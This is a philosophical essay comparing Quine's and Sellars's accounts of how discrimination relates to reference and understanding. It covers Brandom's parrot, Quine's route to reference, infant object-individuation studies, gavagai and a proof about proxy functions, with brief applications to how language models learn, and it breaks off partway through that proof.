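# Discrimination, reference and understanding in Quine, Sellars and language models

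## The question and the two philosophers

To discriminate is to react reliably to things of one kind differently from everything else. To refer is to speak or think about a particular thing or things. To understand is to grasp what a word, remark or situation means. Philosophers of language disagree about how close the ability to discriminate brings a creature to reference and understanding. Two Americans, Willard Van Orman Quine and Wilfrid Sellars, developed opposing answers between the 1950s and 1980. The same question now arises about language models, computer programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

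A thermometer on a kitchen wall reads higher when the kitchen is warmer. A trained parrot squawks "That's red" whenever someone shows it a red thing, and at no other time. A child sees the same things and says "red". Each sorts its surroundings reliably enough for someone else to use its responses. A blindfolded visitor could learn from the parrot that something red was on the table, and the parrot might be more reliable than the child.

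Most people would still say that only the child is talking about anything. The parrot comes from Robert Brandom, a former colleague of Sellars who has developed his ideas. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) argues that the noise has no significance for the bird because it does not know that a red thing is coloured, or that a red thing cannot be green all over. We infer from the squawk that something red is present, just as we would if a photocell tuned to the right frequencies had switched on. When a man reports that the traffic light is red, we can also use what he claims as a premise in our own reasoning. Wanderer observes in *Parrots* that Brandom has several times introduced his whole conception of mind and language by asking how the bird differs from a human reporter who makes the same noise in the same circumstances.

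H. H. Price, one of the philosophers who influenced Sellars at Oxford in the 1930s, spoke of a "thermometer view" of words. Sellars took over the phrase in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) and agreed with Price in rejecting the view. On the thermometer view, "red" means the colour red because the word has the grammar of a predicate and speakers tend to produce it in response to red objects. The objection was that such a theory would describe people as elaborate thermometers.

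On the day the child first says "red" to a red ball, she may understand the word no better than the parrot does. Sellars allowed that a person's early utterances of "This is green" can look just like her later ones without expressing any knowledge. In his view, the later ones count as knowledge partly because she can by then recall the earlier ones as evidence. A single utterance therefore won't reveal the difference between child and parrot, which has to lie in what else the speaker can do or later becomes able to do.

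### The terms, and three questions that run together

Discrimination, technically called differential response, requires very little. As Brandom points out, a lump of iron sorts its environments by rusting in some and not in others. If that were thinking, almost everything would think. Brandom still treats the use of concepts as a kind of differential response, and he adds that learning a response is not enough to make it more than a mere label. This matters for machines, which learn most of their discriminations. Some philosophers who explain representation by the flow of information appeal to learning to separate systems that represent from lumps of iron, so they will not accept Brandom's claim about learning without argument.

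Reference is the relation, if it is one, between an expression and what it is about. Sellars denied that it is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he took statements about what a word means or refers to as classifying the word by its function, so that the German "rot" means red because it plays roughly the same role in German that "red" plays in English. Those who do believe in a relation must explain what establishes it. Referential grounding is whatever does this by making a system's words or internal states be about particular things rather than other things or nothing. Candidates include causal contact with the things and the history of a word in a community of speakers.

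Understanding is harder to define without taking sides. Brandom imagines a woman with a wand whose handle lights up only when she points it at something "grivey". She finds that cats and doorknobs are grivey, but dogs and windowshades are not. She can soon apply the word without a mistake, but she has no idea what she is saying about a cat when she calls it grivey. Brandom concludes that she is labeling things rather than describing them, because she can infer nothing from a thing's being grivey. On his account, understanding a remark means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to make it, and what would be incompatible with it.

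A reader with more faith in discrimination can reply that the woman just has too few discriminations. If she had more, linked to one another and to what she does with cats and doorknobs, there might be nothing more to understanding. The example does not refute that reply. It does show that a person, like a bird, can sort perfectly with a single word and have no idea what the word means.

With these terms in hand it is possible to pull apart three questions which discussions of parrots and machines tend to treat as one:

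- Do the system's words refer?
- Does the system itself refer, as a speaker does when she uses a word to talk about something?
- Does the system understand?

A railway timetable shows that the question about words is separate from the other two. The word "Vienna" on it refers to Vienna, but the timetable itself doesn't refer to anything or understand anything. When a tourist reads out a Hungarian sentence about the station from a phrasebook, his words refer to the station. He is arguably referring to it himself, since he wants to get there and chose the sentence for that purpose, yet he could not say which of the sounds is the word for it. Understanding is also possible without reference. Nineteenth-century astronomers understood the name "Vulcan" and calculated where the planet should be inside the orbit of Mercury, although no such planet existed for the name to refer to.

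The questions are distinct but not independent, because the reference of some words, but not all, depends on the speaker. "Red" is an English word whoever or whatever utters it, so one might say the parrot's squawk has a meaning borrowed from the English speakers who trained the bird. But what "that" refers to on a given occasion normally depends on what the speaker is pointing at or attending to. If the parrot is not referring to anything, it is hard to see how its "that" could refer to anything.

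When a language model produces the sentence "The Danube flows through Vienna", the place names presumably have at least as good a claim to refer as those on the timetable. Showing that the names refer does not establish that the model refers, let alone that it understands. And if someone proved that the model understands nothing, the words in its output would still be as meaningful to a reader as they were before.

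### Quine and Sellars

Quine (1908–2000) taught at Harvard from 1936, and Sellars (1912–89) entered the graduate programme there the following year, though he never finished his dissertation. Both wanted philosophy to defer to science about what there is. Quine held that we identify and describe reality within science "and not in some prior philosophy" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*). Sellars wrote that in describing and explaining the world, science is the measure of all things. Both also rejected the old empiricist picture in which knowledge starts from simple private sensations that the mind takes in ready-made.

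Quine and Sellars disagreed about what a scientific account of a knower has to contain. Quine found the word "knowledge" too vague for technical use and treated the theory of knowledge as a chapter of psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to explain how creatures who get nothing from the world except impacts on their sensory receptors arrive at a theory of that world, and he was happy to use everything science offers to explain it. Sellars thought that no such explanation could be a complete account of knowing. He called it "a radical mistake" to suppose that facts about knowledge can be analysed without remainder into facts of other kinds, and he compared it to defining moral goodness in purely natural terms, which many philosophers also consider a mistake. Given a complete record of a child's stimulations and the habits she forms in response, a follower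 of Quine can regard the serious work as done, while a follower of Sellars will say that it is still open whether the child is entitled to anything she says.

Sellars delivered *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* as three lectures in London in March 1956. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine asks how a linguist could translate an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour alone. He gives his fullest account of how a child learns to talk about objects in *The Roots of Reference* (1974). The two philosophers discussed each other's views in an exchange from 1978 to 1980. Sellars's contribution was *Behaviorism, Language and Meaning* (1980), and Quine wrote a short reply to it.

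Quine does not reduce reference to discrimination, and Sellars does not exclude discrimination from the "space of reasons".

Quine thought reference required more than discrimination. In *The Roots of Reference*, a child who says "Mama", "red" and "water" on all the right occasions is not yet referring to anything. Reference comes only with plurals, identity, pronouns and quantifiers such as "every" and "some", which Quine together called the apparatus of reference. By this standard the parrot does not refer either. Quine and Sellars agree about the parrot but disagree about what more it would need.

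Sellars used the phrase "space of reasons" in 1956, eighteen years before Quine's *The Roots of Reference*, and applied it to knowledge. He wrote that when we call a state one of knowing, we are not describing it empirically but placing it in a space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says". He was arguing against empiricists who wanted observation to need no support from other knowledge, not offering a theory of how words refer. Later philosophers extended the phrase to thought in general. Anyone who presents it as Sellars's reply to Quine's book is therefore reconstructing a debate that did not take place in that form.

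The reconstruction is reasonable, because Sellars gave a warning in the lectures that bears on Quine's project. It concerns how we picture a child learning her first language. We are at home in a world of coloured, sounding, lasting objects, and without noticing it we imagine the child as already dimly aware of that same world, like one of us lost in a strange forest at night. Teaching her to speak then looks like getting her to pick out things that were there for her all along and attach words to them. Although Sellars wrote the warning long before *The Roots of Reference* existed, it is fair to ask whether Quine tacitly assumes in that book that his learner is aware of objects from the start.

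### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters, commonly many billions of them. Its developers split a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and number them. They feed the model a stretch of text, and it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. More exactly, the procedure works to lower the average value of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They never specify what a token stands for. "Vienna" enters as a number or a short string of numbers, and training counts only one kind of error, which is giving too low a probability to what the writer actually wrote next.

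After this stage, a model will continue almost any text but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. In training on feedback, people or other models compare alternative answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the judges prefer. In training on tasks, developers set problems whose results a computer can check, such as a program that has to pass its tests or a calculation with a known answer, and strengthen the tendencies that led to success. The standard for a correct output thus changes from agreement with a text, to approval by a judge, to success at the task.

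The leading systems of 2026 take images as well as text, and they use tools to run programs, search the web and operate other software, with the results returned as further input. A text-only model is now a limiting case, as the parrot roughly always was, though at the opposite limit. The parrot has a link from red things to the word "red" but none from that word to any other. The text-only model has a vast number of links among words, but its only link to red things runs through the people who wrote about them. Which of the two has the advantage depends on whether response to things or connections among words are what count, and Quine and Sellars both thought that both were needed.

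## Quine's account of how a learner comes to refer

### Why the account begins with behaviour

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) holds that language is "a social art", which people learn entirely from cues that others can observe too. He illustrates this with the words "ouch" and "red". A man may say "ouch" because of a pain nobody else can detect, but he learned the word from people who approved when he said it after a visible blow or with a wince, and disapproved when he said it looking unhurt. "Red" is easier to teach because the teacher who approves the word usually has red light falling on her own retina as well.

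Quine concluded that anyone who studies language has to be a behaviourist about it, whatever their view of psychology. Decock (2010) quotes his reasoning in *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics*. Other people observe our speech and correct it in situations they share with us. As long as we pass those checks, what goes on in our minds between them makes no difference to whether we have mastered the language. Quine infers that overt behaviour in observable circumstances can reveal everything there is to linguistic meaning. Decock traces this attitude less to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, Quine's friend and colleague at Harvard, than to Leonard Bloomfield and his followers, American linguists who tried to classify the forms of a language without appealing to meaning.

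This is a doctrine about language, and one can hold it while believing in minds. In *Mental States are like Diseases*, Verhaegh distinguishes three behaviourist doctrines about the mind: that mental states do not exist, that statements about them translate into statements about behaviour, and that they are redundant in explaining what people do. He argues that Quine fully accepts none of the three. On Quine's account, a child learns the word "anxious" when someone sees her worried face and calls her anxious. She later applies the word to states that feel similar but have no outward sign. In his 1980 reply to Sellars, Quine tolerated mental terms as physicists tolerate "electron". Such a term needs no observational test of its own if it helps a larger theory that observation supports.

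The premise about teaching is hard to deny, but the conclusion about meaning goes further. Noam Chomsky, who attacked Skinner's account of language in a 1959 review, thinks that children bring much of the structure of language with them. Someone who agrees with him can accept that parents see only behaviour and still suppose that two children who outwardly use a word in the same way attach different meanings to it. Quine would answer that such a difference could never count for or against anyone's command of the language. That looks to me like a decision about what to call meaning, and the facts about learning don't require us to make it. Quine's account of learning doesn't depend on that decision, only on the premise that a child's first words must be ones she can pick up from public cues, with no language to help her.

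### Similarity, conditioning and the first sentences

No two occasions stimulate a child's senses in exactly the same way, so praise for saying "red" at the sight of a ball would teach her nothing unless she was already disposed to treat some later occasions as similar to this one and others as different. Quine accepts that she has standards of similarity before she learns anything, and in *Pursuit of Truth* (1992) he looks to evolutionary genetics to explain them. Rewards and corrections then build on these standards by showing her how much something can differ from the first ball and still be called "red".

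For Quine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two patterns of stimulation count as perceptually similar for an animal, very roughly, if they tend to lead it to the same response. This is different from physical resemblance at the nerve endings. A driver's stimulation at a red light may match her stimulation at a green light almost everywhere, yet she stops at one and drives on at the other. Quine knew that a notion defined by behaviour could not explain behaviour, and he left the explanation to neurophysiology.

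The first things a child learns to say are observation sentences, which speakers who witness the same occasion immediately agree in accepting or rejecting. "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit" qualify, but "There's milk in the refrigerator" doesn't, because a person's answer normally depends on what she remembers rather than what she is looking at. An infant's "Mama" and "Milk" are one-word observation sentences. She learns each observation sentence whole, so the words in a longer one are at first only syllables to her. Quine calls these sentences the child's "entering wedge" into language because she can learn them without already knowing any language. He also holds that we use them to test scientific theories against observation.

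He gave the link between a sentence and the senses a formal definition in *Word and Object*. Suppose an experimenter shows a man an empty field, asks "Rabbit?" and gets a no. She then shows him a rabbit, asks again and gets a yes. The second stimulation prompted the yes. In general:

- A stimulation σ belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence S for a speaker if and only if there is some stimulation σ′ such that, if someone gave him σ′ and asked S, then gave him σ and asked S again, he would answer no the first time and yes the second.
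- The *negative stimulus meaning* is the same with "yes" and "no" exchanged.
- The *stimulus meaning* of S is the ordered pair of the two, for that speaker at that time and for stimulations up to a chosen length.

The definition of stimulus meaning requires a change of answer because a speaker may assent to a sentence regardless of what he is sensing. A man who knows that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day to the sentence reporting it, whatever is in front of him. The things he sees that day don't prompt his assent, so they don't belong in the sentence's stimulus meaning. The stimulations are patterns of light at the eyes, and their equivalents for the other senses, rather than rabbits, because a good enough dummy rabbit would prompt the same answer.

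Even assent to "Rabbit?" depends partly on what people already know. A man who knows about the dummy will say no, while his neighbour, who sees the same thing, says yes. Quine noticed a related case in 1960. Speakers familiar with a local fly that hovers near rabbits might recognise a half-hidden rabbit by its fly, and a foreigner would miss it. He could find no experimental way to separate what such speakers mean by the word from what they know about rabbits. A second difficulty made him revise the theory. He had at first supposed that two people could undergo the same stimulation, but people's nerves do not match one to one. He eventually required instead that occasions which are alike by one speaker's standards should usually be alike by another's. His account of learning still holds after these corrections, provided that a child's early habits only have to come close to adult usage and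 she can improve on them later.

At this stage the child uses "water", "Fido" and "dog" only to signal recurring features of her surroundings. She says "water" when there is water about and "Fido" when Fido is about, although what connects the occasions for "Fido" is more intricate. It includes the dog seen from every side, his bark, and the smooth way one view of him turns into the next. Glanzberg (2018), in *Quine on Reference and Quantification*, points out that Quine saw no good reason to treat a small child's "Mama" as the name of an individual, when it might equally be a sentence that marks each return of Mama's presence.

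### Compounds, and the word "dog"

The child can combine these words before any of them refers. "Yellow paper" is right when the conditions for "yellow" and for "paper" hold in the same part of the scene. Quine observes in *Pursuit of Truth* that "blue pebble" requires more than "blue, and a pebble". A white pebble beside a blue flower satisfies the conjunction but not the compound, because the blue has to cover the pebble. She learns "in" from what "Mama is in the garden" and "Fido is in the house" have in common.

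The learner comes to assent to some sentences whatever she is looking at. Wherever there is snow there is also white, so she comes to assent to "snow is white" even when no snow is present. She learns small logical words from the pattern of adult verdicts. Adults accept "It's a cat or a rabbit" if they accept either half, and reject it if they reject both. If they reject one half and cannot decide about the other, they suspend judgement on the whole. If they cannot decide about either half, their verdicts on the halves do not settle their verdict on the whole. Someone looking at a small shape in a hedge, for example, may be sure that it is a cat or a rabbit without knowing which. Even "Fido is a dog" does not require the learner to refer to objects. Quine guessed that the sound of "Fido" has some of the effect on a child that the sight of Fido has, and so inclines her to assent to "dog".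 In effect she confuses the word with the animal, and Quine thought that people learn a good deal of language through useful confusions of this kind.

"Dog" begins to differ from the other two words at the next stage in *The Roots of Reference*. The child has learned what makes one view of Fido like another, and likewise for one or two other dogs she often meets. To use "dog" as adults do, she must respond to a likeness among these likenesses, which Quine calls a second-order similarity. Teaching the word also takes more care, because two dogs do not merge into a dog the way two glasses of water poured together are still water. An adult saying "water" can sweep her hand from one puddle to the next, but an adult saying "this is a dog" must keep pointing at the same dog.

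Quine then analyses "dog" by means of "same dog as". The adult points twice, saying "this is the same dog as this", and the phrase is correct when both gestures pick out one dog. Since dogs do not overlap, a single point on a dog is enough to identify it. The dog consists of all the points that are on the same dog as that one. The method would fail for circles drawn on a page, because one point can lie on several of them. Quine found the beginning of the identity predicate, the "=" of logic, in such phrases. "Water" has no similar analysis at this stage, because "same water as" could mean the same kind of stuff, the same puddle or the same portion wherever it has gone. "Fido" does not require a way of counting, since there is only one Fido.

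### Relative clauses, variables and nameless apples

A child who can use "dog" in this way can talk about particular dogs, but only under the heading of "dog". Quine wanted an account of talk about anything whatever, including numbers and sets. He found the route in relative clauses, which let a speaker lift one thing out of a sentence and turn the rest into a description of it:

- I bought Fido from a neighbour who had trained him.
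- Fido is such that I bought him from a neighbour who had trained him.
- Fido is a thing *x* such that I bought *x* from a neighbour *y* such that *y* had trained *x*.

The letters serve as pronouns and distinguish one "him" from another. The child learns that she can switch between the forms because adults accept them in the same circumstances. Quine insists that *x* at first only holds a place for a word. To show that the construction does not yet depend on objects, he applies it to the greeting "How do you do", where "do" is the *x* such that "How *x* you *x*".

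The child has also learned sentences such as "Every dog is an animal" by noticing that "animal" is right whenever "dog" is. Since "thing *x* such that..." behaves like a general term, she tries it where general terms go. "Every dog" becomes "everything *x* such that *x* is a dog", and she treats "animal" in the same way. A logician would write the result as ∀*x* (*x* is a dog → *x* is an animal). She has now acquired quantification, and it remains to explain what the variable stands for.

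The variable could still be holding a place for words. On that reading, which logicians call substitutional, "Some *x* is F" is true if and only if putting some name for *x* yields a true sentence. On the objectual reading, it is true if and only if some object is F, whether or not the object has a name. If one of three apples in a bowl is rotten, "Some apple in the bowl is rotten" is true. But nobody names apples, so no name will turn "*x* is an apple in the bowl and *x* is rotten" into a true sentence. The substitutional reading therefore wrongly makes the original sentence false, and the variable must range over the apples themselves. That is why Quine says the namelessness of apples and rabbits showed that "our variables had gone objectual". If every apple had a name, as every dog in a household does, the two readings would agree and nothing in the child's usage would reveal a change.

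Quine grants reference in the full sense at this stage, though he allows some of it earlier. Glanzberg takes mastering general terms such as "apple" to be the first step towards genuine reference, and quotes Quine in *Word and Object* as saying that someone who has them has already "mastered the scheme of enduring and recurring physical objects". In *Pursuit of Truth* Quine found a hint of objects in the pronoun of "When a willow grows at the water's edge, it leans over the water". The pronoun requires the willow that leans to be the same one that grows at the water's edge, not just some willow in the scene. Yet a child can learn even this as a bare expectation. Quine considered the idea of a body fully formed only when it makes sense to ask whether a ball is the one seen yesterday or another just like it.

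Our three words function more alike at the end of Quine's account than in the middle. "Dog" supplies a predicate for sentences with variables. "Fido" can replace a variable, and Quine thought that a tidy scientific language could replace all names with predicates. The change comes late for "water", when people who know some science come to treat a liquid as a collection of bodies too small to see.

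The stages are less orderly than this summary makes them seem. In the preface to *The Roots of Reference*, Quine says that the child learns the parts of the apparatus of reference together, even small words such as "same" and "another", and gradually adjusts each to the others. He compares the child to a climber in a chimney who keeps herself up by pressing against both sides. He did not claim that children really follow this route, and he conceded that variables might have come from question words such as "which" rather than from relative clauses. He needed only to sketch one way in which a creature that starts with only responses to stimulation could arrive at reference.

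### Does the story assume what it sets out to explain?

Quine claimed only to describe a possible route, so observations of how children actually learn cannot easily refute him. A charge of circularity is more serious, because if the child must already grasp particular objects to take one of the steps, Quine has not described a route from mere response to reference. Sellars raised the same problem in 1956 when he warned against tacitly assuming that the learner already understands the world as we do.

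Gilbert Harman raised a version of the charge in his 1975 review of *The Roots of Reference*. He argued that compounds such as "yellow paper" already involve individuation by place and time. The yellow and the paper have to be in the same place, so it seems the child must be able to tell one place from another. A follower of Quine can reply that the child need only respond differently to scenes where the yellow and the paper coincide and scenes where they lie apart. A simple image-sorting device could do that without re-identifying any place. I think this reply succeeds, but it is harder to make for the later stages.

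To explain "dog" by a similarity among similarities, Quine's account needs the child's views of dogs to fall into one bundle for each dog, so that she can then notice what the bundles have in common. Similarity alone will not bundle them that way, because two black dogs lying on a lawn may look more alike than one of them does lying down and then standing up. The occasions for almost any word can also be sorted into narrower groups: "red" into shades, "water" into puddles and rain, "Fido" into Fido asleep and Fido awake. If a second layer of similarity were enough to pick out individuals, "red" would pick them out too. Pointing does not help, because a finger that follows Mama's red shawl across the room also follows Mama. The phrase "same dog as" does not help either, because the child has to see that two pointing gestures landed on one dog, which is the ability the phrase was supposed to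 give her.

The best answer is that the child follows each dog over time rather than comparing separate views. She groups Fido lying down with Fido standing because she watched the one turn into the other, whereas no such series of views connects the two dogs on the lawn. Quine included these continuities in what unites the occasions for "Fido", and he described human beings as "body-minded" animals from the start. Adults can correct any remaining mistakes. The drawback of this answer is that it attributes individuation to following bodies through space and time, and much less of it to the word "dog".

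Critics can therefore ask whether these bodies are already objects. They argue that to see something as moving or changing shape, one must take it to be a single thing that was there and is now here, and locate it against a background of places that one can find again. A creature without any notion of identity would register only a change in the pattern. Quine would reply by distinguishing following something from identifying it again. He knew that infants expect an object that passes behind a screen to come out at the other side. In *Pursuit of Truth* he attributed this to an expectation that a present feature will continue, all within the specious present, the short stretch of time we experience as now. A dog that recognises its master is responding to a distinctive smell. Neither case resembles wondering whether the penny in one's pocket is the one that was there last week. Quine says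 that to settle that question he would have to reconstruct his movements, changes of clothes and spending, using a whole theory of how things persist.

The reply shows that a creature can react to movement without having the concept of identity, as a motion sensor does. But it does not show that following a body is only responding to a feature. When two balls look exactly alike, an observer who keeps her eyes on the left one is following that ball, though only its present and past positions distinguish it from the other. Quine can decline to call this reference, but the learner in his story relies on this ability, and he never explains how she acquired it.

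The objection to the last stage concerns variables. "I bought Fido" relates me to the dog. "Fido is a thing *x* such that I bought *x*" seems to make a more complicated claim, that I bought something identical with Fido, or ∃*x* (I bought *x* ∧ *x* = Fido). If so, a child who treats the two sentences as interchangeable is already using identity. Quine can instead read "is a thing *x* such that I bought *x*" as one long predicate, like "is brown", and apply it to Fido directly. The result is equivalent to "I bought Fido" and contains no "=".

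The remaining step is learning sentences with "every" and "some". In the sentence about Fido, the name shows what to put in place of *x*. "Everything *x* such that *x* is a dog" contains no name, and a child who does not yet have the idea of a thing has no evident way to know what the variable ranges over. An onlooker can tell from nameless apples that adults' variables range over objects, but this does not explain how a learner's variables come to do so. Quine would admit this gap, because he held that children learn language by short leaps of analogy and not by derivation. A child who treats the long predicate like "dog" and gets adult approval has made one of these leaps. If someone asks what makes her variables range over dogs rather than, say, brief stages of dogs, he can reply that no behaviour settles this for adults either. That reply defends his account of learning, but it puts in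 doubt how much the child has gained once she has finished learning.

### What toddlers, infants and apes do

In the 1960s, Quine suggested that a child who hasn't yet learned plurals, "a" and "another" draws no distinction of kind between words for stuff and words for things. The developmental psychologists Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) tested this on two-year-olds in *Ontological Categories Guide Young Children's Inductions of Word Meaning*. An experimenter showed the child something unfamiliar and gave it an invented name, as in "This is my blicket". It was either a solid object, such as a T-shaped copper pipe fitting, or a substance, such as hand cream, arranged in a distinctive shape. The child then had to choose which of two other things was the blicket. One had the same shape as the original but was made of a different material, and the other was the original material in several pieces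 or piles.

After hearing a name for a solid object, the children mostly chose the thing with the same shape and ignored the pieces of copper. After hearing a name for a substance, they mostly chose the same substance and ignored its shape and the number of piles. The results were the same whether or not a child's own speech already distinguished nouns that take "a" from nouns that take "some", and whether or not the experimenter's wording gave a hint. When the experimenter named nothing, in a third experiment, the choices did not follow this pattern, so the children who heard names were not just matching whatever looked most alike to them.

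These results count heavily against the suggestion that grammar creates the distinction. They are less of a problem for *The Roots of Reference*, where the learner is body-minded before she has any grammar. Quine could add that she has shown only two ways of extending a word, by shape for solids and by material for creams, and that extending a word is still a form of discrimination. Grammar may also have some influence. In *A Cross-Linguistic Study of Early Word Meaning*, Imai and Gentner (1997) repeated the experiment with speakers of English and of Japanese, which does not divide its nouns into count and mass. By the age of two, both groups distinguished complex objects from substances. They differed over simpler things, such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax, which the English speakers were more inclined to classify by shape. Body-mindedness seems to determine how children classify the clear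 cases, with the language they are learning influencing how they classify the doubtful ones.

Infants who do not yet talk offer a stricter test. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, showed infants a toy duck that came out from one side of a screen and went back, and then a ball that did the same on the other side. When the screen dropped, there were sometimes two objects and sometimes one. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so an infant who has inferred that there are two objects should look longer when there is only one. Twelve-month-olds did, but ten-month-olds did not. The ten-month-olds did expect two objects if they had briefly seen both toys at once. Infants seem able to use place and movement to count objects some time before they can use the difference between a duck and a ball.

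A later paper, *The Role of Language in Acquiring Object Kind Concepts in Infancy* (Xu 2002), reports that nine-month-olds expected two objects if they heard "a duck" for one toy and "a ball" for the other, but not if they heard "a toy" for both. This is the evidence most favourable to Quine, since learning that things fall under different words appears to help an infant count them. His critics can point to the ten-month-olds, who kept two things apart by place before they could do so by kind. The critics have the better case on the order of events, because infants can follow bodies before they learn words like "dog", which build on that ability.

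Psychologists disagree about how early infants can use appearance to tell objects apart. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, used a simpler display in which a box went behind a screen and a ball came out at the other side. Infants of nine and a half months and younger looked longer when the screen was too narrow to hide both, as if they had inferred that there were two objects and saw that both would not fit. Krøjgaard, Kingo and Staugaard (2013), in *Object Individuation or Object Movement as Attractor?*, repeated the design with mechanised displays and eye tracking, but found that infants looked longer at narrower screens whether or not the objects differed. A narrower screen leaves the moving object in view for longer, and that alone might hold an infant's attention. Stavans, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic Individuation Failures in Infancy*,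 tried to reconcile the conflicting results by proposing that infants have two systems for keeping count of objects and form no expectation when the two disagree.

Words may help infants tell objects apart, but they cannot be indispensable. Mendes, Rakoczy and Call (2008), in *Ape Metaphysics*, let great apes watch one kind of food go into a box and then find a different kind when they reached in. The apes kept searching, as though the first piece must still be there. By Quine's standard they refer to nothing, and he could say that they merely expect a certain taste. But he could hardly say the same of an infant who sees two toys together and expects two when the screen hiding them drops, since she has kept one thing apart from another without "same", "another" or a plural. Quine may reserve the word "reference" for speakers who have this apparatus. If he does, he has explained how people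 extend an ability to single out bodies until they can speak of anything, including numbers, but he still has to explain the ability itself.

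## Whether behaviour can settle what a word refers to

Quine's last defence of his learner was that no behaviour settles what an adult's words refer to either. He supported this in *Word and Object* with the example of an invented word, "gavagai", and later with a short logical argument that covers every word at once and is much harder to answer.

### Gavagai

Quine imagined a linguist working out a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". After many trials, the linguist finds that people assent to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where English speakers would assent to "Rabbit?", so the two one-word sentences have the same stimulus meaning. He concludes that "gavagai" is a term for rabbits. Quine objected that this conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The term might apply to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life,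 or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its animal. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, so the same situations would prompt assent.

Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its stages and one of its parts. The linguist might therefore point at the ear and then at the tail, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes seems to rule out that "gavagai" refers to stages or to parts, because the two gestures fell on different stages and different parts. But he first has to know which native expression means "same". If the expression he uses means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who talks about stages will also say yes. He can compensate for any change in his translation of "gavagai" by changing his translation of "same", the plural and the rest of the apparatus of reference.

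Linguists who disagree in this way still agree that speakers use the sentence "Gavagai" to report that a rabbit is there. They disagree only about what the term "gavagai" refers to. Quine distinguished this disagreement from his more contentious thesis that two good translators might disagree about what whole sentences mean.

In 1975 the British philosopher Gareth Evans tested the rival interpretations on longer phrases. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out the objection as a trilemma. Suppose "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts, and think of a brown rabbit with one white foot. There are three things "white" might apply to:

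- If "white" applies to white things, the foot is both white and a rabbit part, so "white rabbit" is wrongly true of it.
- If it applies to parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" comes out right and "white house" comes out wrong.
- If it applies to parts of any white thing, the house comes out right, but the foot causes trouble again, because it is part of a white thing.

Jerry Fodor added a similar case. If "rabbit" referred to undetached rabbit parts, an ear still on its rabbit would be both an ear and a "rabbit", but no English speaker will agree that anything is both.

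Williams made the strongest case for Quine's alternatives by writing out systematic rules of interpretation for a sizeable fragment of English. In his rules for stages, the companions of a rabbit stage are the earlier and later stages of the same rabbit. "A rabbit was running and is now sitting still" is true if a stage that is sitting now has an earlier companion that was running. On this interpretation, speakers count companion stages as one rabbit, since counting each stage separately would give infinitely many rabbits for a hutch that held one all Tuesday. Williams had to add to the rules to handle "John read *War and Peace* yesterday", because it concerns a stretch of time rather than an instant. His rules for parts give each part companions in space, so a defender of Quine can answer Evans by letting "white rabbit" apply to a rabbit part only when most of its companions in the same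 animal are white.

Each repair makes the rules more complicated. Evans thought that a theory of what people mean ought to be simple, and that a word should apply to things whose boundaries its users are sensitive to. Quine could accept simplicity as a reason for writing "rabbit" in the dictionary, but he would count the simpler dictionary as something the translator imposes. He held that a translator in this position "is bound to impose about as much as he discovers". A different weakness of his examples is that nobody has shown that the rules for stages or parts agree with ordinary English on every sentence, and Williams does not believe that such a proof is possible. Without one, there may still be a sentence that distinguishes rabbits from their stages.

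### Proxy functions, and a proof

Quine's later argument does have a proof. A proxy function assigns each thing a proxy, and no two things share one. In one of Quine's examples, the proxy of a body is its cosmic complement, the whole universe minus that body. "Tabitha" then names the whole universe minus the cat Tabitha. The predicates are reinterpreted to match, so "is white" applies to the complements of white things and "is a rabbit" to the complements of rabbits. "Tabitha is white" is now true if the complement of Tabitha is the complement of a white thing, which holds exactly when Tabitha is white. Evans's foot example raises no problem here, because the complement of a foot is not the complement of a rabbit. "Same" can keep its ordinary meaning, since two things are identical exactly when their complements are.

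A world of three objects is enough to show why this always works. Mama is asleep, and Fido is chasing Tabitha. The language has a name for each of them and two predicates, "is asleep" and "chases". Let *f* send Mama to Fido, Fido to Tabitha, and Tabitha to Mama, and let every expression follow *f*:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Mama" | Mama | Fido |
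| "Fido" | Fido | Tabitha |
| "Tabitha" | Tabitha | Mama |
| "is asleep" | true of Mama | true of Fido |
| "chases" | true of Fido and Tabitha, in that order | true of Tabitha and Mama, in that order |

"Fido chases Tabitha" was true because Fido and Tabitha, in that order, are on the list for "chases". It is still true, because the names now refer to Tabitha and Mama, and that pair is on the new list. "Tabitha is asleep" was false and is still false, because "Tabitha" now refers to Mama and "is asleep" applies only to Fido.

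To prove this for every sentence, including those with "some" and "every", allow formulas with variables. The claim is that a formula is true under the ordinary interpretation, with its variables standing for certain objects, if and only if it is true under the shifted interpretation with each variable standing for *f* of its former object. The proof builds up from short formulas to long ones:

1. *Simple formulas.* Suppose the terms on either side of "chases" stand for *d* and *e*. After the shift they stand for *f*(*d*) and *f*(*e*). The new list for "chases" contains the pair ⟨*f*(*d*), *f*(*e*)⟩ if and only if the old list contained ⟨*d*, *e*⟩, because *f* never sends two objects to the same one. The same reasoning covers "is asleep" and "=".
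2. *"Not" and "and".* The truth value of the compound depends only on the truth values of its parts, and the parts agree by the earlier steps.
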